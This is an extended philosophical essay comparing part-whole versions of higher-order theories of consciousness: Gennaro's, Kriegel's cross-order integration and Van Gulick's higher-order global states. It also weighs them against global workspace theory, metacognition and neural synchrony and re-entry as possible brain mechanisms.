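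Kriegel supports the charge with a case from the philosopher Charles Siewert, who imagined a blindsight patient who can prompt herself to judge what is in her blind region and then make second-order judgments about those judgments. Kriegel supposes that she might also form a second-order judgment about her unconscious perception. The sum of the perception and that judgment would exist, but the perception would still be unconscious, so a sum can't be enough for consciousness. Gennaro can reply that her judgment is presumably conscious, and that on his account of introspection a conscious thought is a distinct state. But this reply only restricts the kind of thought that counts, and leaves unexplained what joins the right kind of thought to a perception.

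In a reply in the same journal issue as Kriegel's paper, Gennaro said that the whole in his account is a complex. Kriegel allows that he may have misread Gennaro and points to two pages of Gennaro's 1996 book that favour this reading. A complex needs a relation between its parts that could end while both parts continued to exist, and Gennaro's writings suggest two candidates for that relation.

Gennaro requires the concepts in M\* to match those in M◊ at least partially, so not every perception with a thought about it yields a conscious state. This requirement selects which sums are conscious states, but it doesn't turn a sum into a complex. Two gloves that match in colour and size keep matching unless one of them changes. Similarly, if M◊ and M\* match and have their contents essentially, they can't stop matching while both survive.

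The other, more promising candidate is feedback in the brain. The 2016 paper refers to "significant neuronal feedback between lower- and higher-level brain regions". Adams and Shreve had objected that a theory resting on such loops relies on processing far below anything a person could access, and so is no longer a higher-order theory. Gennaro answered that feedback can be both unconscious and higher-order. In the tomato case, activity in the woman's visual areas would influence the areas responsible for her thought, and vice versa. Suppose that the return signals stop for a moment while both activities continue. If her conscious state depends on the loop, the state has ended although both of its parts survive, so it was a complex. The relation between the parts is also causal, not just spatial and temporal. But the parts must be able to exist without the loop, and whether they can is an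 empirical question, because activity that the loop sustains might fade as soon as the loop stops.

Gennaro's remarks about timing also favour the complex reading. He says that the unconscious perception and the unconscious thought both occur before the conscious experience, or at about the same time. If they occur before it, both exist for a few milliseconds without the conscious state, whereas their mere sum would exist as soon as they both did. But he also calls conscious experiences "the products" of sensory input and thought. A product need not contain everything that produced it, and Gennaro's view requires the conscious state to contain the thought.

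Gennaro can therefore claim that the conscious state is a complex if he makes feedback a condition for its existence. He cites feedback loops in his 2015 reply to support counting the thought as part of the state, and in his 2016 reply to answer Adams and Shreve, but in neither does he say that the state would end if the feedback did. Feedback alone also doesn't make two things into one state. A thermostat and a boiler continually affect each other, and an engineer can still regard them as two devices. Rosenthal could likewise accept every loop that Gennaro describes and say that it connects two mental states.

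It is also uncertain which regions the loops would have to connect. Gennaro expects to find the higher-order part in areas that represent the self. Other HOT theorists favour the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, but he objects that the experiments supporting this tend to require introspection. His reviewer disagrees about one experiment, by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham, in which people pressed a button to say whether they had been shown a diamond or a square, then reported whether they had seen it or guessed. The reviewer thinks both answers are judgments about the shape, not about the person's own mind, though the second looks more like a report on the person's own seeing than he allows.

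If feedback unites the parts, wide individuation is no longer optional. Whether the woman is in one state or two depends on what her brain is doing, so individuating her states narrowly would give the wrong number.

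## Kriegel's cross-order integration

Kriegel holds that a person is in a conscious state only if a cognitive process has united the state's parts. He calls his theory cross-order integration because this process joins a first-order representation to a higher-order one. When the woman in the kitchen looks at the tomato, M◊ forms first and then helps to cause M\*. If M\* is a thought of the right kind, she now has everything that HOT theory requires, but according to Kriegel she is not yet in a conscious state. Her conscious sight of the tomato, M, exists only once the process has unified M◊ and M\*.

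Kriegel and Rosenthal therefore disagree about when her seeing becomes conscious. If integration takes time, there is a short interval in which she has both representations but they aren't yet integrated. Rosenthal would say that her seeing is already conscious, and Kriegel would have to say that it isn't. When Kriegel explains why awareness is immediate, he writes as though M exists as soon as M\* has formed. That would be right if M needed only its two parts, but on the integration theory the parts must also be integrated, so M forms slightly later. The interval may last only a few milliseconds, and it would be hard to detect because people report their experiences much later.

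### Inferring and binding

In a footnote, Kriegel explains that he counts as integration any process in which two states or contents are "superseded by a single mental state or content that encompasses both". He gives two examples. One is conscious inference, as when someone who believes that a wall is white, and also believes that it is rectangular, infers that it is white and rectangular. The other is binding, which the brain carries out without the person's help. When a car goes past, the brain combines information from the visual and auditory cortex into a single representation of the car's colour and sound.

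These models differ in whether the ingredients survive. A person who infers that the wall is white and rectangular still believes that it is white, so the new belief does not replace the old ones. It is less clear that a separate representation of the car's colour survives binding. "Superseded" suggests that the ingredients are replaced, whereas "encompasses" suggests that they are still there. Kriegel's theory requires them to survive. If integration destroyed M◊, M\* would represent something that no longer existed, and if it destroyed both, M would lack the parts the theory gives it. So he presumably means that M◊ and M\* still exist but are no longer separate states.

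Kriegel says that the process behind consciousness is probably neither of these, but that the mind may well have other ways of integrating information. This is reasonable, but in the 2007 paper he doesn't spell out what M represents, though we can do so for the belief about the wall and the bound representation of the car. He also doesn't say what starts the process, or why it would join some perceptions to the thoughts about them and not others.

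### What an integrated state can do

We might recognize integration by its effects even if we can't yet describe the process. Kriegel argues that unifying two states should change the causal powers of the whole they make up, whereas merely summing them would not. He infers that experiments could in principle distinguish his theory from HOT theory.

The beliefs about the wall suggest what such a difference might look like. In a footnote to *Consciousness as Intransitive Self-Consciousness*, Kriegel (2003) answers people who think it arbitrary whether we count one mental state or two. He points out that someone can believe two things without believing their conjunction. For example, a host may believe that her stew contains peanuts and that her guest is allergic to them, yet serve him the stew because she hasn't put the two beliefs together. She would mention the peanuts if asked for the recipe,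 and she would avoid peanuts when buying him chocolates, but she would take his bowl away only after putting the beliefs together.

Kriegel gives no comparable example for M in the 2007 paper, but we can construct one. Suppose the woman is sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones in poor light. M◊ represents one tomato as ripe, and M\* represents her seeing of it as unclear. If M◊ and M\* are not integrated, M◊ leads her to put the tomato in the ripe basket, and M\* leads her to remark that she can't see well. If they are integrated, she carries that tomato to the window before deciding. To do this she has to connect her doubt about her seeing with that particular tomato, which she might fail to do if she merely had both representations at once.

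This would show that M◊ and M\* had been brought together, but not that they had become one state. Two people who carry a piano that neither could lift alone are still two people. A HOT theorist can say that the perception and the thought are separate states that jointly caused the woman to go to the window. Likewise, the host's two beliefs might have made her act without her forming a third belief.

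One trip to the window is much weaker evidence for Kriegel's view than he would have if integration changed nearly everything that M◊ and M\* did. Hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a fire, but water puts most fires out and differs from both gases in many other ways, so chemists have good reason to treat the molecule as a thing in its own right. Similarly, if M◊ and M\* had hardly any separate effects once they were integrated, a psychologist would gain little by describing them as two states.

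### How the view changed

Before Kriegel came to think that conscious states need parts, he defended literal self-representation in his 2003 paper on intransitive self-consciousness. He noted that some of his opponents, including Rosenthal, accept that a few mental states represent themselves, and he took this as an admission that such states are not inherently mysterious.

In the same year, Kriegel (2003), in *Consciousness, higher-order content, and the individuation of vehicles*, compared a view descended from Brentano's with higher-order monitoring, the broader family that includes HOT theory. A vehicle is the state that carries a content. Both sides agree that a conscious state figures in a higher-order content, but they disagree about whether the conscious state itself or another state carries that content. Kriegel argued that this difference is "smaller and more empirical" than it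 first seems. If so, the dispute depends on how to count vehicles, and integration gives him a way to count them.

Kriegel later listed that paper and *Naturalizing Subjective Character* (2005) among his statements of the integration model. By 2007 he was more cautious about literal self-representation. He wrote that it isn't enough to claim that conscious states just do represent themselves, and he referred readers to the 2005 paper for more on the causal obstacle.

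A second paper from 2007 applied the theory to the brain. According to *Kriegel's Cross-Order Self-Representation*, a summary on the website of the television series Closer To Truth, Kriegel distinguished a "floor-level" representation of the world, a higher-order representation of the floor-level one, and the functional integration of the two. The floor-level representation determines what an experience is of, and the other two elements explain why there is any experience. Integration here produces a representation whose functional role exceeds the sum of its components' roles. Elsewhere in Kriegel's work this larger role is a likely effect of integration, but here it is part of the definition. Whether the brain ever integrates a perception with a thought about it in this sense is still an empirical question.

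*Subjective Consciousness* (2009) contains Kriegel's fullest statement of the theory. Levine reports that Kriegel now models integration on perceptual binding, although in 2007 Kriegel had said it was probably a different process. Kriegel speculates that the same mechanism, groups of neurons firing in synchrony, may produce both. The book's official thesis is still that a conscious state represents itself. Since integration joins M\* to M◊ without making M\* represent the whole state, M, Kriegel adds that M\* represents M indirectly. In 2007 he had called integration and indirect representation compatible and perhaps "reinforcing", but now he relies on both. He also holds now that the higher-order content, not the floor-level content, determines what an experience is like, which matters when the two differ.

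Three years later *Philosophical Studies* published several articles on Kriegel's theory, including Van Gulick's *Subjective consciousness and self-representation* (2012). Kriegel replied to his critics in the same volume with *In defense of self-representationalism* (2012), whose title shows that he had not given up self-representation. Closer To Truth still presents cross-order integration as his view, including the comparison with binding, and mentions no retraction. This is some evidence that he holds it today, though the profile is not his own statement.

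### Two contents in one state

The comparison with binding makes the theory more definite, but Levine thinks it also makes it harder to defend. In his example, one part of the visual system represents something as red and another part represents something as square. Binding replaces these with a representation of one thing as both red and square. Levine objects that Kriegel gives no idea how a first-order content and a second-order content could merge in a similar way.

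The two contents are difficult to integrate because they are about different things. M◊ represents a tomato as red, and M\* represents M◊ as occurring. If the brain assigned both properties to a single object, as it does with redness and squareness, the woman would perceive a tomato that was also an event in her own mind. Inference is a better model because a conjunction can have two subjects. M might represent that there is a red tomato and that she is seeing it.

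Levine says that Kriegel's account exchanges the mystery of consciousness for the mystery of the Trinity. His main objection is a dilemma. If M◊ still represents the tomato and M\* still represents M◊, it is unclear in what sense they form a single psychological state, however closely the brain connects them. But if their contents merge, it is unclear why the state should still have two parts. Merging would also bring back the causal obstacle, which Kriegel avoided by having one part cause the other.

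The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because a single representation can have parts with their own contents. "The tomato is red and the pepper is green" is one sentence, though one clause is about the tomato and the other is about the pepper. Kriegel can accept that M◊ and M\* keep their contents and deny that this makes them two states. But two clauses form one sentence partly because a speaker can do things with the whole, such as denying the conjunction without saying which clause is false. Kriegel would have to identify something the mind does with M that it doesn't do with M◊ or M\*, so his theory depends on the claim about extra causal powers.

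### Integration without awareness

Binding also raises doubt about whether integration has anything to do with awareness. When the brain binds the sight and sound of a car, the result represents the car, not the seeing or the hearing. So integration can join two contents without making a person aware of her own mental states.

This doesn't refute Kriegel, because he never claims that all integration produces awareness. One of the integrated items also has to represent the other, and in the car example neither does. Siewert's reflective blindsight patient is supposed to show that representation isn't enough either. According to Kriegel, her perception stays unconscious because it isn't integrated with her judgment about it.

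There is also evidence that integration can be unconscious from start to finish. In ordinary binding, only the process is unconscious, since a pedestrian consciously perceives the car. Bownds (2014), in *Information integration without awareness*, reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch and colleagues concluded in a review that integration doesn't require consciousness, but that unconscious integration is limited. They also concluded that consciousness allows people to integrate information over longer stretches of space and time, and that novel or high-level semantic integration may require it.

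That last possibility could be a problem for Kriegel. Joining a perception to a thought about it seems like high-level integration, and if consciousness has to be present before such integration, the integration can't produce it. Kriegel can reply that the evidence is compatible with consciousness and integration arising together. On his theory, the woman's perception becomes conscious by being integrated with the thought about it, so we shouldn't expect to find that integration in an unconscious state.

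Siewert's patient is a more serious problem. Kriegel allows that her judgment about what is in her blind region can form a complex with her second-order judgment about that judgment. He denies only that her perception belongs to such a complex. But suppose she too is sorting tomatoes, and her unconscious perception leads her to guess that one is ripe. She judges that her perception in that region is unreliable, so she moves the tomato to where she can see it properly. Her perception and her judgment about it have together led her to do much the same thing as the woman who went to the window.

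If the trip to the window was evidence of integration, this behaviour seems to be evidence of it too, so the patient's perception ought to be conscious, but by hypothesis it is not. Kriegel could say that she connects her perception with her judgment only through a guess, whereas in ordinary seeing the connection is direct. That may be right, but it depends on a difference between direct and indirect integration that he has not described. He also can't use the fact that her perception is unconscious to prove that it isn't integrated, because the lack of integration is supposed to explain that fact. Berit Brogaard has raised a similar worry about the whole theory. According to Closer To Truth, her worry is that the kind of representational structure Kriegel specifies might occur in states that no one would call conscious.

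### Degrees of integration

If an integrated state is one whose role exceeds the sum of its parts' roles, then integration comes in degrees, because the role can exceed that sum by a little or a lot. The woman's doubt about her seeing might affect which tomatoes she takes to the window but not how confidently she tells her husband that they are ripe. There may be dozens of such effects, and she could show any number of them. Kriegel's talk of one state superseding two, however, suggests that integration either happens or doesn't.

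One could say that M exists only when there is enough integration, but any exact threshold would look arbitrary. Kriegel's complaint about Gennaro, that only our decision makes the parts one state, would then apply to Kriegel's own account in borderline cases, though not in clear ones. Similarly, chemical bonds vary in strength, and some attractions between atoms are too weak to count clearly as bonds, but water still clearly consists of molecules.

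Alternatively, consciousness could come in degrees along with integration. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi asks what determines how conscious a system is, and why people are much less conscious in dreamless sleep than when awake. He answers with Φ, a graded measure of how much information a system integrates. But Φ measures the integration of a whole system, and Tononi doesn't require any part of the system to represent another.

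If Kriegel took this option, a weakly integrated experience of a tomato would be less conscious than a strongly integrated one. This might describe a person who is falling asleep, but not someone who sees a tomato in poor light, since she may be fully conscious of a tomato that looks dim. Psychologists could perhaps measure integration by how much the effects of M\* depend on M◊, but Kriegel would still need a reason to think that the experience becomes less conscious as integration weakens.

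## Van Gulick's higher-order global states

Van Gulick begins with one large state that contains the perception, whereas Gennaro and Kriegel each begin with a perception and an awareness of it and then look for something to join them. On Van Gulick's view, the organization of the large state already amounts to an awareness of the perception, so the person needs no further thought about it. Kriegel lists three of Van Gulick's papers, from 2001, 2004 and 2006, among the versions of Kriegel's own general approach. The view is usually named after the title of the 2004 chapter, *HOGS (Higher-Order Global States)*.

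### Recruitment

A woman is driving home while she plans dinner. She steers round a parked van, and a minute later she couldn't tell anyone that it was there. David Armstrong used a case like this to argue that people can see things without consciously seeing them, since a driver who saw nothing would crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possibility, that such a driver sees consciously but outside the focus of her attention, or forgets at once. Suppose Armstrong is right, and that the van's door now swings open and she becomes conscious of the van. On Van Gulick's account, roughly the following happens:

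1. At first her perception of the van has a narrow role. It guides her hands on the wheel, but it doesn't affect what she is thinking or what she could report.
2. The opening door draws the perception into the network of states that currently occupies her mind, including her memory of the road, her plans and her sense of where she is. New connections form in both directions.
3. With these connections, the perception acquires a wider functional role. The woman can now mention the van, remember it later and wonder whether someone is about to step out. The perception may also change in itself, perhaps by becoming more detailed.
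4. The perception is now a component of a single global state, along with her experience of the road, the radio and her own hands.

Van Gulick calls this process recruitment, and it can be reversed. If the woman returns to planning dinner, her perception of the van may lose its new connections and go back to merely guiding her hands.

Van Gulick can answer the problem of the rock better than Gennaro can, because recruitment changes what a perception does, and a mind can't recruit a rock. But so far the perception has only gained influence. Van Gulick still has to explain why the woman is now aware of seeing the van, and not just of the van.

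### Awareness without an added thought

Philosophers call a state intentional if it is about something, as a perception is about a van. A *metaintentional* content is about such a state, for example that it is a perception, or that it is a perception of a van. In HOT theory, a separate thought has this content. Van Gulick thinks a global state can have such content implicitly, through the way its components work together.

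He had developed the underlying idea of implicit understanding long before. In *A Functionalist Plea for Self-Consciousness* (1988), he argued that a system can have information about its own psychological states without formulating it, because the information can lie in the procedures the system applies to those states. Knowledge of grammar is similar. Few English speakers could state the rule about the order of adjectives, but they understand it in the sense that they say "big red van" and not "red big van".

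The driver can show the same kind of understanding of her own mental states. While she looks at the van, she remembers a skip that stood on the same street last week and imagines a cyclist coming round the corner. She steers round the van, ignores the skip, and slows down in case there is a cyclist. If a lorry blocks her view of the van, she leans to one side to see it again. She treats the first state as a perception from a particular place, the second as a memory, and the third as imagining a mere possibility. She does this without thinking "I am seeing a van and remembering a skip."

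The driver's own position is implicit too. She sees the whole scene from one place, and she can use what she sees without first working out that she is the one sitting there. For Van Gulick, this unified point of view helps make the global state a form of self-awareness.

The proposal also avoids the usual form of the causal obstacle. If a state's implicit content depends on what it enables a person to do, the global state doesn't have to cause itself in order to be about its own components. The proposal comes closest to containment among the four arrangements of parts and wholes, since the awareness belongs to the whole and the perception lies inside it. Kriegel objected that awareness seems to belong to the experience, but Van Gulick could answer that the woman's experience is the whole scene, including the road and the radio, not just her perception of the van.

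### Is implicit content too easy to have?

Mice also treat what they see differently from what they remember. A mouse that sees a cat runs away, whereas one that remembers a cat may only become cautious. If this is enough for metaintentional content, such content is very common and may also occur in unconscious states. The absent-minded driver steered round the van before she was conscious of it, so her visual system was already treating one of its states as information about what was in front of her.

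Van Gulick can reply that implicit understanding comes in degrees. In the abstract of his 2006 chapter *Mirror, mirror -- is that all?*, he points out that consciousness and self-awareness both have many forms and levels, and recommends asking how a specific sense and degree of one relates to a particular sort of the other. The driver's unconscious perception would then involve very little self-awareness, because it affects little beyond her steering, and recruitment would add much more. This seems right, but it makes the amount of implicit self-awareness depend on how widely the mind uses a state, and one could suspect that the wide use alone explains why the state is conscious.

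Another doubt is whether implicit self-awareness is representation at all. *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, a post on The Brains Blog, describes a view on which experience carries information that relates to the subject but does not represent the subject. If a man sees a branch at head height, ducks, and thinks "I nearly hit that", he can't be right that someone nearly hit it but wrong about who. On this view, that is because his experience didn't represent him, and so couldn't misrepresent him. He makes the relation to himself explicit only when he applies the concept of himself.

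If the driver's point of view works this way, being at the centre of the scene doesn't give her a representation of herself, let alone of her seeing. Van Gulick's theory would then not be higher-order in the ordinary sense, because the standard argument for such theories assumes that being aware of something means representing it.

Van Gulick can reply that a sleeping person may treat images produced by her own brain as if she were seeing a real van, so a mind can treat a state as a perception when it is not one. This seems to be a mistake about the state, and the possibility of mistakes gives some reason to speak of content. The reply works better for awareness of mental states than for awareness of the self. This helps Van Gulick because the transitivity principle mainly requires awareness of mental states, although it also requires the woman to be aware of the states as her own.

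### The same perception or a new one?

On Van Gulick's account, recruitment can change a state both internally and in its relations to other states. This raises the question of whether the perception in step 4 is the same state as the perception in step 1.

A perception may remain the same state when it joins a global state, just as a violinist who joins an orchestra plays differently, and plays different things, but remains the same person. If so, the woman's perception of the van existed unconsciously and then literally became conscious. It could also survive the end of the global state, as a violinist can outlive an orchestra. The global state would then pass Kriegel's test for a complex.

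But Van Gulick, as a functionalist, identifies mental states by their roles, whereas a violinist is not identified by hers. In step 3 the role of the perception changes drastically. If its whole role makes it the state it is, the original perception ceases to exist when the woman becomes conscious of the van. Van Gulick would do better to say that only a core of the role matters. That core is present throughout the process, since the van always helps cause the perception and the perception always helps the woman deal with the van. The core may lack an exact boundary, but so do most things that change over time.

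The alternative is that a new perception replaces the old one. In 1979 the British prime minister went from being a man to being a woman, but no man became a woman, because Margaret Thatcher had replaced James Callaghan. "Her perception of the van became conscious" might likewise be true only because a perception that was conscious from the start replaced an unconscious one, which no longer exists.

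This would not refute higher-order theories in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their main motivation is the belief that all, or at least most, *types* of mental state have both conscious and unconscious varieties. Some perceptions of vans could be conscious and others unconscious even if no single perception ever changed from one to the other. But replacement would weaken the idea of recruitment, because the mind would be producing a new member of the global state instead of adding an existing one. The new perception might also be unable to exist outside the global state. If so, the global state would end only when some of its components did, so it would no longer count as a complex.

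We can reach a compromise by distinguishing a state from its vehicle. Perhaps the same activity in the woman's brain continues throughout, constituting first an unconscious perception and then a conscious one. On this reading, recruitment applies to the activity. Whether the *state* becomes conscious then depends on how finely we distinguish states, which is a less interesting question than whether the activity continues.

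There is some evidence that not every perception can be recruited. The neuropsychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a patient, D.F., who could not tell which way a slot was turned, yet could post a letter through it almost normally. They concluded that people have one visual system for guiding action and another for recognizing objects, and that only the second produces conscious perceptions. If they are right, and if the driver's steering relied on the first system, then the perception that guided her hands never became conscious. Her conscious perception when the door opened belonged to the second system. It might have already existed unconsciously and then been recruited, or it might have been new.

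### Global workspace theory

Much of this resembles a better-known theory that has no higher-order part. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind consists largely of specialized, unconscious processes that run in parallel and compete for access to a "global workspace" with limited capacity. When a process gains access, the workspace broadcasts its information to the others. Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed the idea into a theory of how the brain works.

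According to global workspace theory, the driver becomes conscious of the van when information about it enters the workspace and becomes available for speech, memory and planning. This covers the first three steps of recruitment fairly well, but it doesn't require her to be aware of her own perception. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore classifies the theory as first-order, meaning that it explains what makes a state conscious without appealing to any awareness of that state.

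In *Consciousness and Self-awareness*, Van Gulick (2022) combines his version of higher-order theory with the neuronal version of workspace theory. He argues that implicit self-awareness is "a pervasive feature" of the integrated states that form in the workspace. Axel Cleeremans and colleagues had already described HOGS as an attempt to reconcile the two theories in *Learning to be conscious* (2019).

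A workspace theorist can ask what the higher-order element adds to the combined theory. If every state in the workspace comes with implicit self-awareness, the combined theory and ordinary workspace theory imply that the same states are conscious and differ only in their explanation. Van Gulick can say that broadcasting makes a perception conscious *because* it makes the person implicitly aware of the perception, whereas Baars can say that broadcasting is enough. Someone who already accepts the transitivity principle has a reason to prefer Van Gulick's explanation, but others will see self-awareness as a side effect. Levine's worry about Kriegel, that functional role might as well explain consciousness directly, seems more serious for Van Gulick because the implicit content he describes depends so heavily on functional role.

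Van Gulick could sharpen the disagreement by claiming that a mind might broadcast information without organizing it around a point of view. The combined theory would then predict that the broadcast is unconscious, and ordinary workspace theory that it is conscious. The nearest everyday case is absorption. A man engrossed in a film may say that he forgot himself, and in 2006 Ilan Goldberg and colleagues published brain data under the title "When the brain loses its self". But the man was still conscious of the film. This counts against theories that require him to think about himself. It is harder to use against Van Gulick, because the man still saw the screen from his own seat and would have leaned to see past someone tall. Van Gulick's theory is flexible enough to accommodate this case, but that flexibility also makes it hard to test.

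The higher-order element may also help explain why a person's conscious contents belong to a single subject. Vraný (2017), in *Naturalizing the Unity of Consciousness*, distinguishes the unity of a person's conscious contents at one time from the unity of the subject who has those contents and can reflect on them, but argues that the two can't be treated separately. Broadcasting explains fairly directly how the sight of the van and the sound of the radio can influence the same decision, but less obviously why both belong to one subject who can think about them as hers. Van Gulick's implicit point of view is at least aimed at this problem. Vraný prefers predictive coding, on which the brain constantly predicts its own input, but he considers its explanation incomplete too.

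### Why a workspace might need metacognition

Shea and Frith (2019), in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, offer a more practical reason to add something higher-order. Metacognition is the mind's monitoring and control of its own processes, such as feeling unsure of an answer. They argue that a workspace can't do its job properly unless the representations it broadcasts include a metacognitive component, such as a degree of confidence.

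It is easy to see why confidence would be useful. Suppose that the woman, home from her drive, judges the ripeness of a tomato on a scale from 0 to 10. By sight it seems to be an 8 and by touch a 4. A standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse square of its typical error:

estimate = (8/*s*² + 4/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

Here *s* is the typical error of sight and *t* is the typical error of touch. In good light, if *s* is 1 and *t* is 2, the combined estimate is 7.2, close to the 8 she sees. In poor light, *s* might rise to 4, and the estimate would fall to 4.8, close to the 4 she feels. If the workspace broadcast only the numbers 8 and 4, the best other processes could do would be to average them, which gives 6 in any light.

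This suggests a modest part-whole structure, in which each broadcast representation has one component that concerns the tomato and another that concerns how far to rely on the first. It also gives the second component a clear function, which we did not find for Kriegel's M\*.

However, the second component may not be higher-order. It could be a claim about the tomato ("The ripeness is 8, give or take 1") or about the woman's sight ("My sight of the tomato is reliable"). The formula works equally well with either, so its usefulness doesn't show that the mind represents its own states. Even if the claim is about her sight, a rating of reliability need not include the thought that *she* is seeing something.

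Confidence is also distinct from consciousness. In fog, a person may consciously see a shape but have no confidence about what it is, and Rosenthal has argued against using confidence as a measure of consciousness. Moreover, Shea and Frith's argument concerns what a workspace needs to work well. Metacognition could be indispensable for that without being what makes the workspace's contents conscious.

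Baars has replied that Shea and Frith's proposal departs less from his theory than it seems to, because his 1988 version already implied two varieties of metacognition. If so, workspace theorists can accept their point without becoming higher-order theorists. *The Role of Metacognition in the Global Workspace Theory of Consciousness* (Osaka, 2025) also addresses what metacognition is for, introducing the subject with William James's suggestion that consciousness was added to steer a nervous system that had grown too complex to regulate itself.

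Cleeremans and colleagues make the stronger claim that consciousness requires at least that one is "sensitive to one's sensitivity", and they place this sensitivity below the level of the person's own thoughts. It is close to Van Gulick's implicit awareness, and closer than a confidence rating has to be. But they assume this requirement from the start, so it can't settle the dispute with someone who thinks that broadcasting is enough for consciousness.

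### Transformation instead of containment

All part-whole theories assume that the original perception remains as a part of the whole. Vraný rejects a similar assumption about self-reflection. He argues that a reflective state is a "representational transformation" of the state reflected on, not a higher-order state that contains it as a proper part.

Suppose the woman thinks that the tomato is overripe, and then notices that she is thinking so. On the containment view, her reflective thought contains the original thought and something that makes the whole a thought about her own mind. On the transformation view, her mind has reworked the original thought into a new one, which keeps the information about the tomato but presents it as something she thinks. The new thought doesn't contain the original, just as bread doesn't contain the dough it was made from.

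Vraný explains why the containment view is tempting. People can reflect on their current thoughts whenever they like, so it is natural to model reflection on perception, as though a self were looking at objects that were in the mind anyway. But a person who reflects on a thought also realizes immediately that she is the one thinking it, whereas perceiving an external object doesn't guarantee whose it is. Transformation could explain this difference, because she has only one thought at a time, which changes when she reflects, so she never has to match the owner of one thought with the owner of another.

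The view is less plausible if the original state has to stay in use. The woman can go on looking at the tomato while she reflects on how it looks to her, and her perception seems to keep guiding her hand as she reaches for it. The transformation would have to preserve everything the perception was doing, and one could then reasonably say that the perception had survived and gained something. The view suits thoughts better, because they come and go more easily.

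Vraný's claim is about reflection, whereas Van Gulick's theory is meant to cover ordinary consciousness, so both could be right. The woman's perception of the van might be a component of a global state until she reflects on it, and then change into something else. But if recruitment itself replaces the perception with a successor, becoming conscious is already a transformation. The conscious state would then come from the unconscious perception without containing it as a part, as bread comes from dough.

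## Neural binding as the realizer

Kriegel's cross-order integration needs a brain process that joins a perception to the awareness of it. In *A cross-order integration hypothesis for the neural correlate of consciousness*, Kriegel (2007) proposed that neurons join the two by firing in synchrony. If he is right, synchrony realizes integration, meaning that integration consists in synchrony, much as the temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules.

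### From the theory to the brain

Researchers usually look for the neural correlate of consciousness by comparing what a person's brain does when she sees something with what it does when she misses it. According to Closer To Truth, Kriegel complains that this method can turn up a feature that goes with consciousness without explaining why it does. He started from his theory and asked what in the brain could supply the three elements it requires. When the woman in the kitchen sees the tomato, they are roughly these:

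1. The floor-level representation is activity in her visual cortex that represents the tomato.
2. The higher-order representation is activity in her prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that represents her seeing.
3. The integration is synchrony between the visual and the prefrontal activity.

Kriegel left open which parts of the prefrontal cortex higher-order representation requires. According to the scoping review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, he considered the anterior cingulate cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. Higher-order representation might require any one of them, any two or all three, which makes seven hypotheses. He chose prefrontal regions because representing one's own states requires the mind to direct its resources at itself, and researchers associate these regions with executive control and metacognition. This is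 fairly weak evidence, since executive control also includes abilities such as task switching, which need not involve representing anything mental.

Kriegel is more specific in a later chapter, *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, where he takes the correlate to be synchrony with raised activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, though he supposes this "purely for the sake of exposition". Among other experiments, he cites one by Lau and Passingham that compared two conditions in which people distinguished diamonds from squares equally well but reported seeing the shape more often in one than in the other. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active in the condition where people reported seeing more. We would expect this if the region represents a person's own seeing, but also if it merely helps people decide what to report.

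### Synchrony as a binder

Kriegel borrowed synchrony from research on how the brain binds the features of an object. Suppose a long green pepper lies beside the tomato. Some neurons in the woman's visual system respond to red, some to green, some to round shapes and some to long ones. All four groups are now active, but that alone doesn't determine which colour belongs to which shape. The brain could match them by timing. If the neurons for red and round fire in the same brief bursts, and those for green and long fire together in the gaps, each colour is paired with the right shape.

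The classic evidence comes from Wolf Singer and his colleagues' experiments on cats. *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* recounts their finding that separate groups of neurons in the visual cortex, even in opposite hemispheres, synchronized their rapid firing in a way that reflected global properties of the stimulus. In one experiment, two groups synchronized when a single long bar swept across both places they responded to, but not when two short bars crossed those places in opposite directions. Francis Crick and Christof Koch then suggested that gamma oscillations, at around 40 cycles a second, play a key role in consciousness.

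These results show that synchrony tends to occur when two features belong to one object, but it could be a by-product of one bar driving both groups, so we can't conclude that the brain uses it to bind the features.

Kriegel also appealed to patients who misbind features. Shown the tomato and the pepper, such a patient might report a red pepper. These mistakes show that the brain has to bind features and can fail to, but not that it binds them by synchrony. They also reveal a difference between ordinary binding and Kriegel's kind. The patient still consciously sees a colour and a shape, though he pairs them wrongly. On Kriegel's theory, there should be no experience at all when a perception and the awareness of it fail to bind. His theory may well imply this, but the comparison with ordinary binding gives no reason to expect it.

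It also matters what counts as synchrony. *Can self-representationalism explain away the apparent irreducibility of consciousness?*, which draws on Kriegel's 2009 book, describes it as a matter of neural states sharing the property of firing at a particular rate. That seems too weak, since neurons in two people's heads can fire at the same rate. Neuroscientists usually require the two rhythms to keep a steady relation in time. One measure, pairwise phase consistency, works as follows. On each of *N* trials, let θ be the lag between the two rhythms, expressed as an angle, so that half a cycle is 180 degrees. Then:

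consistency = the average of cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) over all pairs of different trials *i* and *j*

If one rhythm trails the other by a quarter of a cycle on every trial, the difference in lag between any two trials is zero and the consistency is 1. If the lag varies at random, the positive and negative values cancel and the consistency is close to 0.

Even in this stricter sense, synchrony is a relation in time, and Kriegel denies that a merely temporal relation can turn parts into a complex. To be consistent, he has to say that synchrony matters because of its effects. The neuroscientist Pascal Fries has proposed that neurons respond more readily at some points in their rhythm than at others, so groups whose rhythms are suitably aligned influence each other more. Kriegel could adopt this proposal, but then the integration would consist in the influence, and synchrony would only make that influence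 possible.

### Re-entry

The other main candidate is re-entrant processing. Signals from the tomato reach the primary visual cortex at the back of the woman's brain and travel on to later visual areas and towards the front. In re-entrant processing, later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, which respond again based on this feedback.

According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that people can be conscious only if there are feedback loops to the primary visual cortex. He relies mainly on recordings of the brain's electrical responses, which show that visual information can reach prefrontal areas without any experience.

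Some evidence links re-entry to ordinary perception. When a monkey looks at a textured patch on a textured background, neurons in its primary visual cortex at first respond equally to both, but about a tenth of a second after the picture appears, they respond more strongly to the patch. Lamme and his colleagues found that anaesthesia removes this late difference but leaves the early response. The delay suggests that later areas have had time to send signals back, though slow connections within the primary visual cortex might also contribute.

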